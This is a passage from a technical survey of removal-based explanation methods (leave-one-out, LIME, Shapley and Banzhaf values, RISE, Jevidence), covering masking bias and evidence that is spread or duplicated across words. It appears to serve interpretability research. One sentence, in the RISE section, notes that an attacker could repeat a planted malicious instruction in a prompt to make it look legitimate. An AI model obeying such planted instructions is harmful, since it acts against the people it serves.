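### Do more natural replacements improve explanations?

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that Kim and colleagues' averaging method explains classifiers better than deleting each word in turn. The tests used BERT classifiers for film reviews, sentence pairs and questions about longer passages.

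Pham and colleagues first reproduced the result of Kim and colleagues, who had replaced the highest-ranked words with BERT's suggestions and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. On film reviews, averaging scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507, where lower is better. When Pham and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked words instead, the order reversed, with 0.473 for averaging and 0.424 for deletion. Each method did better on the test that removed words the same way it did. Averaging was no better than deletion on measures meant to avoid this bias, such as retraining the classifier without the top-ranked words, and it agreed less well with the words that people had highlighted.

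One cause is built into the formula. The language model's candidates include the original word. Let q be the likelihood of that word, f the classifier's probability for the real text, and r its average probability over all the other candidates. The fall in probability is then

f − [q · f + (1 − q) · r] = (1 − q) · (f − r),

which can never be more than 1 − q. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a likelihood of 0.979. Averaging therefore cannot lower the probability by more than 0.021, even if the classifier depends entirely on that word. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", the limit is 0.0003.

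Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times, and the words that BERT could guess from context still had importance values near zero. This problem is common, because BERT's first guess was the missing word in roughly half to two-thirds of cases, depending on the dataset.

A predictable word adds little to what the rest of the text already conveys, but this fact about English doesn't justify giving the word a low value, because an explanation is supposed to show what the classifier's output depends on.

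The other cause is that leave-one-out doesn't damage the text much in the first place. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost under different changes:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Longer passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Many words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

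LIME deletes about half the words in each version of a text, so natural replacements could help it more. When Pham and colleagues filled each gap with the word BERT predicted as most likely, LIME improved slightly but consistently on the measures that involve retraining. Its agreement with human highlights did not improve.

Pham and colleagues' result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that language-model replacements do badly when many words are missing, though the two seem to conflict. Hase and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy, while Pham and colleagues measured the quality of the explanations. Pham and colleagues also compared BERT's words with deletion but not with the mask token, which might have helped LIME just as much.

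### Training the classifier to accept gaps

If the problem is that classifiers are unfamiliar with missing words, the most direct remedy is to train them on texts with words missing. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with at least half its words removed and the label unchanged. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more.

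The training also changed how important the removed words appeared to be. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted answer. That probability fell by 56 percentage points in ordinary BERT models and by 32 points in the specially trained ones. They take such gaps as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can strongly distort measures of importance. But part of the difference may reflect a real change in how the model uses words, since a model trained on texts with most of their words missing may learn to use evidence from more parts of the text.

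Madsen and colleagues developed this idea into a general training method for RoBERTa. The method leaves half the texts in each training batch complete and masks a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%, in each of the others. On 16 datasets, accuracy on complete texts did not fall. The main drawback was that training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training was also sometimes unstable on two artificial reasoning tasks, where up to three of five runs of the larger model failed to converge.

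The difference between ordinary RoBERTa classifiers and those trained with masks is clearest when every word is masked. The only information left is the length of the text, so a classifier should do about as well as one that always chooses the most common label. The classifiers trained with masks did that well, but the ordinary ones did worse.

Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test that compares a network's internal values for a masked text with its usual values for masked texts. Only the classifiers trained with masks passed consistently. Passing means the test found no sign of a problem, which doesn't prove there is none. Madsen and colleagues could not measure how much more faithful the training had made explanations, because their measure of faithfulness requires a model that can handle masks.

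The recipe starts from a model that has already learned to fill in masked words, which most large language models have not. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend it to the original training of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model. Such a model learns to restore texts in which any share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. The mask therefore stands for "no information here" from the beginning of training. They formally require that any change used to explain a model be of a kind that its training included, and they call this requirement validity. They then measure the importance of an input token by its leave-one-out value, which is how much the score of an output token falls when the input token is masked.

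Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the model also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. Steerling-8B is also designed to generate text, so its results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

### Correcting the output or rewriting the text

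Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible for someone who can only send texts to a classifier and receive its output. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. They aim to remove what earlier research called missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when parts of its input are missing. In an example from medical imaging, a model that had correctly detected a brain tumour changed its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, although the tumour was still visible.

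They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label for complete inputs and for inputs with random gaps. If z is the list of scores for the different labels, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The correction is fitted so that the label for an incomplete input matches the model's own label for the complete one. For m labels this takes only m² + m numbers, and the fitting problem has no false optima in which the procedure could get stuck. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing words, because the bias changes with the size of the gaps.

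They tested the method on images, tables and text. For text, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, on medical exam questions. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did, and it did not lower accuracy. However, they report better LIME and SHAP explanations only for brain scans, so the correction's value for explaining text classifiers is less certain.

Such a correction also has limited use for leave-one-out explanations. If a classifier has a single score z, like the one for the three-word review, the correction becomes a · z + b, with the same a and b for every text with one word missing. This can change which removals flip the label, but as long as a is positive, the words keep the same order of importance, even if that order is wrong.

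*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the altered texts fluent. The method chooses which words to keep, and a large language model fills the gaps without changing the rest. It produces 20 versions of each text. It prompts the language model to preserve the predicted label in half of them and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. Like LIME, it then fits a simple additive formula to the classifier's outputs.

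Mihaila and colleagues tested this on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared the resulting rankings with words that people had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what chance would give, the scores were:

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

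These results measure agreement with people, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The method's design may also favour such agreement, because it tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and the replacements depend on what the language model has learned about what makes a text positive or hateful. LIME scored well below chance on two tasks, which is surprising and may not be due only to broken text.

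The 150 explanations took almost 58 minutes when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled the gaps left by removed words. That is about 23 seconds each, longer than Snapchat's moderators needed on average to judge a post. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested the method on longer documents.

### Is it still the same model?

An obvious objection to retraining or correcting a classifier is that the result is no longer the classifier someone wanted to explain. Hase and colleagues largely accept this objection. They write that if a trained model's confidence falls when a word is masked, there is no doubt that the masking caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if its training data had included masks is asking about a different model.

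An explanation of a retrained copy may be wrong about the original model, even if the two are similarly accurate. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues note that two models with the same performance can work in very different ways internally and have contradictory explanations for the same input.

The objection no longer applies if the retrained classifier is the one people use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar insist that researchers should measure the model that is deployed. A company building a new classifier can train it with masks from the start, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and then explain that same classifier.

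An auditor examining a classifier already in use doesn't have this option. Correcting the scores changes the classifier less than retraining does, but Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is still an altered classifier. An auditor could correct the scores only for the incomplete texts, which would leave the prediction being explained unchanged. But the explanation would then compare a real output with an adjusted one, and nobody could check it by running the original classifier alone.

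Fluent replacements don't require changing the classifier, but they make the explanation depend on the model that generates them. For an existing classifier, it is therefore safest to say what replaced the words, as in "the label changes when these two words are masked". Repeating the test with the words deleted, and then with a few substitutes, shows whether the result depends on the mask.

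## Why does removal mislead when evidence is spread across many words?

Leave-one-out works best when a few words decide the label. It can mislead when the evidence is spread out, because removing a single word then changes almost nothing. Evidence can be additive, meaning that many words each add a little to the score, as in a long review full of mild praise. It can also be redundant, meaning that any one of several words or passages is enough for the label. For example, if a review calls a film "excellent", "superb" and "wonderful" and the classifier needs only one such word, the other two still support the label after one is removed.

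### Many words that each add a little

Suppose a classifier gives each of a document's forty different words a weight of 0.1 and has a bias of −1. The score is 40 × 0.1 − 1 = 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.953. Removing any one word lowers the score to 2.9 and the probability to 0.948, a drop of about 0.005. A tool that listed only words whose removal lowers the probability by at least 0.01 would list none, although the forty words together raise it from 0.269 to 0.953.

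The drops are small because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high scores. The forty leave-one-out values therefore add up to only 0.19, while removing all the words lowers the probability by 0.68. Shapley values do add up to 0.68, at 0.017 per word, because they also include a word's effect when many of the others are missing.

None of this happens if leave-one-out measures the score. Each of the forty words then gets exactly 0.1, for a total of 4.0. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't single out any word, because all forty contribute equally.

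Flip sets are harder to interpret. Removing thirty words leaves a score of exactly 0. If the classifier still calls that positive, flipping the label takes 31 removals, and any 31 words will do. The document therefore has

C(40, 31) = 273,438,880

minimal flip sets, all equally good. SEDC, Martens and Provost's search algorithm, finds one of them after 776 calls. This takes all 30 rounds of extension that the published version allows, so a forty-first word of the same weight would have made the search fail. Which set it finds depends only on how it breaks ties. It is true that removing those 31 words flips the label, but a reader might conclude that the other nine matter less, when all forty have the same weight.

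Keeping words instead of removing them gives a shorter explanation. Ten words are enough for a score of 0, so Carter and colleagues' search for sufficient subsets divides the document into four sets of ten. Readers can correctly infer that the document contains about four times the evidence needed for that score. They may also infer that it contains four separate arguments, although any other division into tens would also give four sufficient sets.

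LIME fits an additive formula to the outputs for many altered texts and usually displays only the largest coefficients. An example in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows the top six. In the forty-word document, all the coefficients would be equal if LIME could test every version. Because it tests only a sample, which six words it shows depends on chance, and another run may show six different ones, though either list covers only 15% of the evidence.

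### Several words that are each enough

A second invented classifier outputs 1, for "positive", if a text contains at least one of the words "excellent", "superb" and "wonderful", and 0 otherwise. A text consisting of all three words has eight possible versions, depending on which words are removed, and all of them get a 1 except the empty text.

Leave-one-out gives each of the three synonyms a value of 0, because the other two keep the output at 1. A word that the classifier ignores also gets 0. Measuring the score instead of the probability doesn't help, because neither changes until the last synonym is removed.

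Durrett calls this problem saturation in *CS378*, a university course on natural language processing. In one of the course's examples, a classifier labels "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!" negative with a probability of 0.97. Deleting "not" lowers the probability only to 0.8, because "terrible" is still there. Gradients can miss redundant evidence for a similar reason.

Greedy search also works poorly here, because it chooses each step by comparing the effects of single removals. Suppose the text has 37 more words, none of which affect the classifier's output. SEDC first tries removing each of the forty words alone, and the output stays at 1 every time. If it breaks ties at random and always extends its latest set, it keeps removing arbitrary words until two of the three synonyms are gone. Removing the third then flips the label. The first flip set found this way contains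 21.5 words on average, and only three of them matter. Putting words back one at a time, as long as the label stays negative, would reduce the set to those three.

The prediction changes only when all three synonyms are removed, because any one of them is enough to support it. Carter and colleagues' method identifies each synonym as a separate sufficient subset, which describes this classifier well.

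The Shapley value of each synonym is 1/3. If we add the words to an empty text one by one, the first synonym raises the output from 0 to 1 and the later ones add nothing. Each synonym is the first of the three in a third of the possible orders. With n synonyms, each has a Shapley value of 1/n for the same reason.

Another method removes words at random, giving each word an even chance of staying, and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs. The formula gives each of the three synonyms a weight of 1/4. This is the word's Banzhaf value, the average change in output from adding the word, with all sets of the other words counted equally. Adding "excellent" changes the output only when "superb" and "wonderful" are both missing, which is true of one in four sets. With n synonyms, the other n − 1 must all be missing, so the value is (1/2)^(n−1). For three synonyms, the fitted formula is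 0.5 plus 0.25 for each one present. It predicts 0.5 for the empty text and 1.25 for the full text, but the classifier outputs 0 and 1.

| Measure | Value of each of n synonyms | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added on its own | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/n | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Linear fit to uniformly random removals | (1/2)^(n−1) | 0.250 | 0.002 |

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are weighted sums of the same classifier outputs, taken with different sets of words removed. When any one of several synonyms is enough for the prediction, a synonym's score depends on how much weight the method gives to the change in output between having no synonyms and having one. Leave-one-out gives that change no weight unless the text contains only one of the synonyms.

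The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values matters more as the number of synonyms grows. With ten synonyms, the Shapley values still add up to 1, but the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.02. A word that reliably adds 0.01 to the output would then rank above each synonym by Banzhaf value, even though the synonyms decide the label.

### What LIME reports about synonyms

Mardaoui and Garreau explain that LIME's standard method for text first chooses how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses which ones. Copies of the document with most of the words missing are therefore fairly common. If a long document contains ten synonyms, LIME removes all ten in about one copy in eleven, compared with one in 1,024 if each word had an independent 50% chance of being removed.

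Mardaoui and Garreau derive formulas for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of versions grows. If all versions count equally, the formulas give each of n synonyms in a long document about

6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)],

which is 0.3 for three synonyms and 0.045 for ten. By default, LIME gives more weight to versions with few words missing, and this lowers the value for three synonyms to about 0.17.

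This weighting can even change a coefficient's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, LIME gives the word "came" a negative coefficient when the weighting strongly favours texts close to the original, and a positive one when the weighting is more even. They know of no principled way to choose the weighting.

They also study a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". When all three words are present, leave-one-out gives each of them 0. When LIME weights all the altered versions of a long review equally, its coefficients are about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two, and close to 0 for the rest. LIME finds the right words, but nobody could work out the rule from these numbers, because a classifier that added 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two would get almost the same explanation.

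### Telling the two kinds apart

Removing several words together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects can distinguish additive from redundant evidence. Removing ten words from the forty-word document lowers the score by 1.0, ten times the effect of removing one. For the three synonyms, the separate effects add up to 0, but removing all three together lowers the score by 1.

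The comparison between removing words together and removing them separately should use the score, because probability makes purely additive evidence look partly redundant. Removing 31 words together from the forty-word document lowers the probability by 0.48, but the drops from removing them separately add up to only 0.15.

Removing words together also requires knowing which words to group. A text with forty different words contains 9,880 groups of three, and only one of those groups may consist of the synonyms. Real documents can also contain both kinds of evidence, and we can learn the proportions only by experiment.

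### What does a duplicate deserve?

The values in the table differ partly because there is no agreed way to divide credit between words when either could have had the same effect. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between them, in shares that add up to the total change in output.

However, the shares depend on how the text is divided. If "excellent" and "superb" count as a single phrase, there are only two pieces of redundant evidence, and each gets 1/2. The phrase then gets less credit than its two words did separately (2/3), while "wonderful" rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Banzhaf values avoid the first effect, since a merged pair's value is always the sum of its members' values, here 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But "wonderful" still rises, from 1/4 to 1/2. Covert and colleagues say the choice between the two properties may depend on the use.

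Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, approach the problem through the theory of causation. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so a simple test of what would have happened otherwise finds no cause at all. Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some other votes had changed. They define its degree of responsibility as

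1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the vote decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one more switch changes the result, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1.

Each of the three synonyms becomes decisive only when the other two are missing, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. This equals its Shapley value, but the two measures can differ. In the forty-word document, thirty other words must be removed before any one word becomes decisive, so each word has a responsibility of 1/31 for the label. Each word's Shapley value for the label, counting positive as 1 and negative as 0, is 1/40. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1.

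When every word counts in the label's favour, a word's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flip set that contains it. In the review "warm, funny, moving", "warm" and "funny" have a responsibility of 1/2 each and "moving" has none. Responsibility also indicates how robust the label is. Chockler and Halpern point out that if three interchangeable parts each have a responsibility of 1/3, the system still works if any two fail.

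In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. If a causal model records only who threw, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Similarly, a classifier might read from left to right and stop at the first synonym, or it might check all three. Both methods would give the same result on any given version of the text, so removing words could not show which synonyms the classifier had used.

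Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a duplicate should be given no importance. They study language models that generate text, and the parts of their prompts, such as instructions and retrieved documents, but the problem is the same as for classifiers. They worry that an instruction that appears five times may seem to matter five times as much, and that someone who plants a malicious instruction in a prompt could make it look legitimate by repeating it.

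Their method is called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation) and is unrelated to an earlier method for images with the same name. It measures how much information part of a prompt provides about the output when all the other parts are already known:

I(C_i ; T | all other parts) = average of log [ P(T | all parts) / P(T | all parts except C_i) ],

where C_i is the part and T the output. RISE then divides each result by the sum over all parts, so that the scores normally add up to 1.

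Sengupta and colleagues introduce the idea with the example of a visitor asking three people for directions to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The visitor turns left. The researchers argue that A should get most of the credit and B almost none, because B adds nothing to what A said.

But their formula doesn't give this result. Once either A's or B's advice is known, the other's adds nothing, so one of their corollaries states that two exact duplicates both get zero. If C also gets about zero, as they say it should, nobody gets credit for the left turn.

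The corollary also conflicts with another of the paper's results, that adding redundant material leaves the scores of all the original parts unchanged. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction with a positive score, and someone adds an exact copy. The instruction should keep its score under this result, but the corollary implies that its score falls to zero.

Like leave-one-out, RISE measures what each part adds when everything else is present, so it would give all three synonyms a score of zero. In a test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, RISE had the same average results on both reported measures as a version of leave-one-out that removes whole parts of the prompt. In another test, on 20 examples, RISE split credit between duplicates less than a removal method did but more than an attention-based method did.

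When words A and B provide the same evidence, crediting only A requires an order. If A comes first and each word gets credit only for evidence that earlier words did not provide, A gets all the credit and B gets none. Leave-one-out and RISE treat every word as the last, testing each word on its own treats every word as the first, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. These methods measure different things, so a value of zero for a duplicate can correctly show that removing that copy alone would change nothing, but it does not mean that the classifier ignores the evidence in that copy.

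### When one number per word is not enough

Word scores that are meant to be added together cannot fully describe the three-synonym classifier. Each synonym alone raises the output by 1, so each should get a score of 1. But the scores would then add up to 2 for two synonyms and 3 for all three, although the output never rises above 1.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, turn this argument into mathematics. Let a_i be the number given to word i, and f(S) the output when only the words in S are present. The insertion error for S is

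| f(S) − f(empty text) − Σ a_i |,

where the sum runs over the words in S. The deletion error compares the same sum with the fall in output when the words in S are removed from the full text. Adding up the errors for all possible sets S gives a total for any list of numbers.

One of their theorems concerns a function of d features that outputs 1 only if all of them are present. Removing one or more features lowers the output by 1, so the numbers for the features in every group should add up to 1. This is impossible when there are two or more features. The theorem gives a lower bound on the total deletion error of any list of numbers. This bound can be calculated by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

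Adding synonyms to an empty text leads to the same calculation, because any group of them raises the output by 1. For three synonyms, giving each word a value of 1/2 achieves the smallest total insertion error, 2. Shapley values give a total error of 3, the linear fit's values of 1/4 give 4, and leave-one-out's zeros give 7. For deletions, though, the zeros are the best choice, with a total error of 1 that comes entirely from removing all three words.

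You and colleagues calculated the smallest total for 2 to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. For this function, there is an exact answer. All the features play the same role, so equal numbers are at least as good as any others. If d is even, giving each feature 2/d minimises the total, which is then

C(d, d/2) − 1.

This does grow exponentially and reaches 184,755 for 20 features.

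The number of possible groups grows even faster than the total error, so the average error per group falls from 0.29 for three features to 0.18 for twenty. But errors can still be large for small groups. With twenty synonyms, the best value for each is about 0.1, although any one of them alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

Another theorem shows that insertions also cause problems when words work only in combination. It covers functions that count how many of two overlapping groups of features are fully present. For example, a classifier that detects negative reviews might add 1 if a review contains both "never" and "funny", and another 1 if it contains both "never" and "moving". The best set of scores gives "never" 1 and the other words 0. These scores are still wrong for "never" alone, which adds 0, and for all three words together, which add 2.

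Scoring groups of words solves this problem. If "never" with "funny" counts for 1, "never" with "moving" counts for 1, and a group counts only when it is complete, the scores match the effect of every insertion and deletion. You et al. prove that this works for any function that is a sum of m terms, each a product of powers of the features in one group. Each term becomes zero when one of its features is missing, so m groups are enough for zero error.

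They use this idea to build classifiers that make predictions from groups of words. One network selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the words. The original classifier scores each group separately, and another network weights the scores. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the original BERT classifier had an error rate of 31.8%, compared with 36.6% for the group-based version and 47.5% when using only the 20% of words that LIME ranked highest. Using several groups therefore preserved much more of the classifier's accuracy than using one list of top words.

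These groups are less helpful when evidence is redundant. Writing the three-synonym classifier as a sum takes seven groups: 1 for each single word, −1 for each pair, and 1 for all three together. Ten synonyms would take 1,023 groups, although "any one of these ten words is enough" describes the same classifier.

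## How often is evidence spread in practice, and what helps?

Martens and Provost gave an early answer in a study of web pages, where they measured how many words must be removed to change a label, which is the size of a minimal flip set. They used 25,706 pages, half of them with adult content, and trained a linear classifier that labelled 96.2% of the test pages correctly. With a limit of 30 words, SEDC, their greedy search, found a flip set for 84% of the "adult" labels they examined, and the smallest sets averaged 15.1 words. SEDC finds the smallest possible set for a linear classifier, so removing 30 words or fewer would not have changed any of the other 16%. For a nonlinear classifier, the search succeeded for 82% of pages, with an average of 11.1 words.

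Wrong labels were easier to flip than right ones. Flipping the label took an average of 9.2 word removals for pages wrongly labelled "adult" and 15.3 for pages labelled correctly. The search succeeded for 90% of the wrong labels and 76% of the right ones. These figures must come from a different sample of pages than the overall figures of 84% and 15.1 words, because no mixture of the two groups gives both.

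The difference is probably because wrongly labelled pages tend to have scores closer to the threshold. One page with a score of 0.12 lost its label after removing only "searches" and "airline". Another, with a score of 1.50, kept its label until 35 words were removed. The size of a flip set therefore depends on both how far the score is above the threshold and how widely the evidence is spread. A page just above the threshold can flip after two removals even if a hundred words contributed to its score, so 84% is not the share of pages with concentrated evidence.

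Martens and Provost say the pages without a short flip set have "too much evidence". At one extreme, a page contains many words that each add a little. One of their examples needed about 40 removals. At the other extreme, many words are each strong evidence, so the score starts high and stays above the threshold even after large drops. In both cases, they suggest showing the best partial explanation, the set of words that has lowered the score most so far.

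They found about 25 flip sets per page on average, which they took as a sign of substantial redundancy. But additive evidence also produces many flip sets, such as the 273 million for the forty-word document. The first three sets for one page shared six words, including "hardcore" and "bondage", and differed only in the seventh, which was "ac", "access" or "all". Removing the six shared words left the score just above zero, so removing any one of the other three words, though each contributed little, was enough to bring it below.

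### A thousand words that hardly matter

Verma audited a fake-news classifier and found evidence spread across a whole vocabulary. The real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed the obvious giveaways, such as the agency's name, subject labels and duplicate articles, but a simple linear classifier still reached an F1 of 0.981. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of "fake" labels that are right.

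Verma then deleted the words with the largest weights:

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The strongest words included "said", "video", "image" and the names of weekdays. They reflect the difference between a news agency's house style and that of websites, and house style shows in almost every sentence.

Verma never says outright that the classifier was retrained after each deletion, but implies it by removing the words from the vocabulary, along with every two-word phrase that contained them. A retrained classifier can rely more on words it had largely ignored before. If Verma did retrain it, the small drop in F1 shows that the remaining words carry much of the same information, not that the original classifier could do without the 1,000 words. With the original weights, F1 might have fallen further.

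A separate comparison also suggests that the evidence is redundant. Classifiers given only the titles reached an F1 of 0.927, those given only the body text reached 0.977, and those given both reached 0.981. Either part alone was therefore enough to label most articles correctly, so removing the title might barely change the output of a classifier given both.

These are averages over a corpus, so the classification of a particular article may still depend on a few words. But an auditor can't stop such a classifier from relying on style by deleting a list of suspicious words. The style also had little to do with truth, since the classifiers ranked false statements above true ones only slightly more often than chance when Verma tested them on short political statements from another dataset.

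### Facts that appear more than once

Long documents often repeat information. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, describe a report on an election in which 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than in the past. Pages 7 and 34 each give this percentage in a chart and in a sentence. Masking the chart on page 7 leaves three other places where a model can find it.

To measure how often evidence is repeated, researchers examined 420 questions from two benchmarks about visual documents, such as PDFs with charts and tables. They counted a copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing. In the main sample from the first benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a copy outside the location the benchmark listed as the evidence. In the second benchmark, where a system chooses among 15 candidate passages and images, the figure was 28%. The AI model Claude annotated the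 questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. Their checks suggest that Claude missed some copies and that the true share is about a third in both benchmarks. Among questions about financial reports, 14 of 26 had a copy, compared with 4% of those about tutorial slides.

Yuan and colleagues then tested the effect of masking only one copy of a fact. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the required fact, and covered the relevant lines with grey boxes. One model read only the pages' text, with a marker in place of each hidden line. For each model, the table covers only the questions with a copy of the required fact that the model had answered correctly when nothing was masked.

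| Model | Correct without a mask | Still correct with the listed evidence masked | Still correct with every known copy masked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 19 | 5 |

For 41% to 56% of these questions, depending on the model, the answer stayed the same after the first mask but changed after the second. The usual test would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the fact. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers.

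The 41–56% covers only questions that have a copy and that the model answered correctly, so it does not describe documents in general. Multiplying it by the share of questions that have a copy, a fifth to a third, suggests that masking one location would mislead for very roughly 8% to 18% of correct answers. These results are only indirect evidence about text classifiers, because there were few questions and the models write their answers instead of choosing a label, although the text-only model had the highest rate.

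Masking also failed a validity check for InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol, because both still answered too many questions whose fact was supposed to appear only once. Usually, the fact was still visible elsewhere on the pages. Missing such copies would make the effect of copies look smaller, because the model can then still answer under both masks.

Copies can also distort the benchmarks used to compare explanation methods. One benchmark was built by masking parts of a page one at a time to find the evidence for each answer, and filtering out ambiguous cases. It kept 78 of 115 questions without a copy but only 11 of 30 with one. A benchmark built this way contains fewer of the questions on which removing one passage fails, so it probably makes leave-one-out look better than it is.

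### Where leave-one-out misses the evidence

The largest of these measurements comes from *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), which studied "System One" models, classifiers built from language models. Such a model receives a document, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability without writing any text. The paper tested these models on 3,279 questions from seven datasets, on subjects including contracts, company finances and clinical trials. People had marked the passages that support the right answer.

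Cheng and colleagues divided each document into passages, such as sentences and table rows, with a median of 36 per document. Their main measure for comparing methods was how often a method's top-ranked passage was one that people had marked. A passage picked at random would be a marked one 9.9% of the time.

Their own method, also called Jevidence, learns to predict leave-one-out values without removing anything:

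1. On 44,747 training questions, remove each passage j in turn and record d_j = P(answer | whole document) − P(answer | document without j), where "answer" is the one the classifier originally chose.
2. Record how much attention each passage receives near the end of the classifier's input. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on one token when it processes another.
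3. Give each kind of attention a weight, and add up the weighted attention to get a value s_j for each passage. Choose the weights so that s_j and d_j correlate as closely as possible within each document.

After training, the method calls the classifier once, to produce the answer, and adds only 2% to 7% to the running time. Training does not use the human marks.

Jevidence ranked a marked passage first more often than the leave-one-out values it had learned from. With Jeff-1.1-Large, a version of the language model Gemma-4-31B-it with extra training for classification, Jevidence did so for 90.3% of questions, compared with 78.4% for leave-one-out. With Gemma-4-31B-it itself, the figures were 88.9% and 62.9%.

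To find out why, Cheng and colleagues ran the classifiers twice more on each question, once without any of the marked passages and once with only those passages. They then put each question in the first of these categories that fitted:

- One passage moves the answer: removing a single marked passage lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05.
- Only the marked passages together move it: no single removal has that effect, but removing all of them does.
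- There is evidence elsewhere: removing all the marked passages lowers the probability by less than 0.05, but keeping only those passages preserves the answer with at least half its original probability. Removing the whole document changes the answer.
- The document isn't needed: this category contains the remaining questions, most of which the model can answer without the document.

When one passage moved the answer, leave-one-out trailed Jevidence by 1.2 percentage points for Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 for Gemma-4-31B-it. In the other three categories, it trailed by 20 to 30 points for Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 for Gemma-4-31B-it.

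These gaps also give a rough idea of how often no single marked passage moved the answer. Let s be the share of such questions and g the average gap between the two methods on them. For Jeff-1.1-Large, the overall gap is 11.9 points, so

1.2 · (1 − s) + g · s = 11.9.

Since g is between 20 and 30, s is between about 37% and 57%. The same calculation for Gemma-4-31B-it gives 57% to 73%. Both ranges include the questions that the model could answer without the document, which are not cases of spread evidence.

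The human marks show which passages support the right answer, not which ones the classifier used. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find evidence relevant to the question rather than information that influences the prediction. Their results are therefore better evidence of plausibility and relevance than of faithfulness. If a classifier doesn't need the document, leave-one-out should give every passage a low value. Pointing to the marked passage may then help a user check the answer, but it misrepresents what the answer depended on.

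Leave-one-out fails most clearly when removing all the marked passages changes the classifier's output but removing any one of them has little effect. The method then gives each passage a low score, even though the classifier depends on them together.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues is open to a similar reading. They asked classifiers whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct. The proposed answer was the right one, a wrong one or the letter "x". Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally often in all three cases, while leave-one-out did much worse with wrong answers and with "x". They present this as an advantage of Jevidence, but a classifier can reject "x" as the answer to a calculation without reading the report. Removing a passage should then have little effect, and a faithful explanation should change when the proposed answer does.

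### Removing larger pieces

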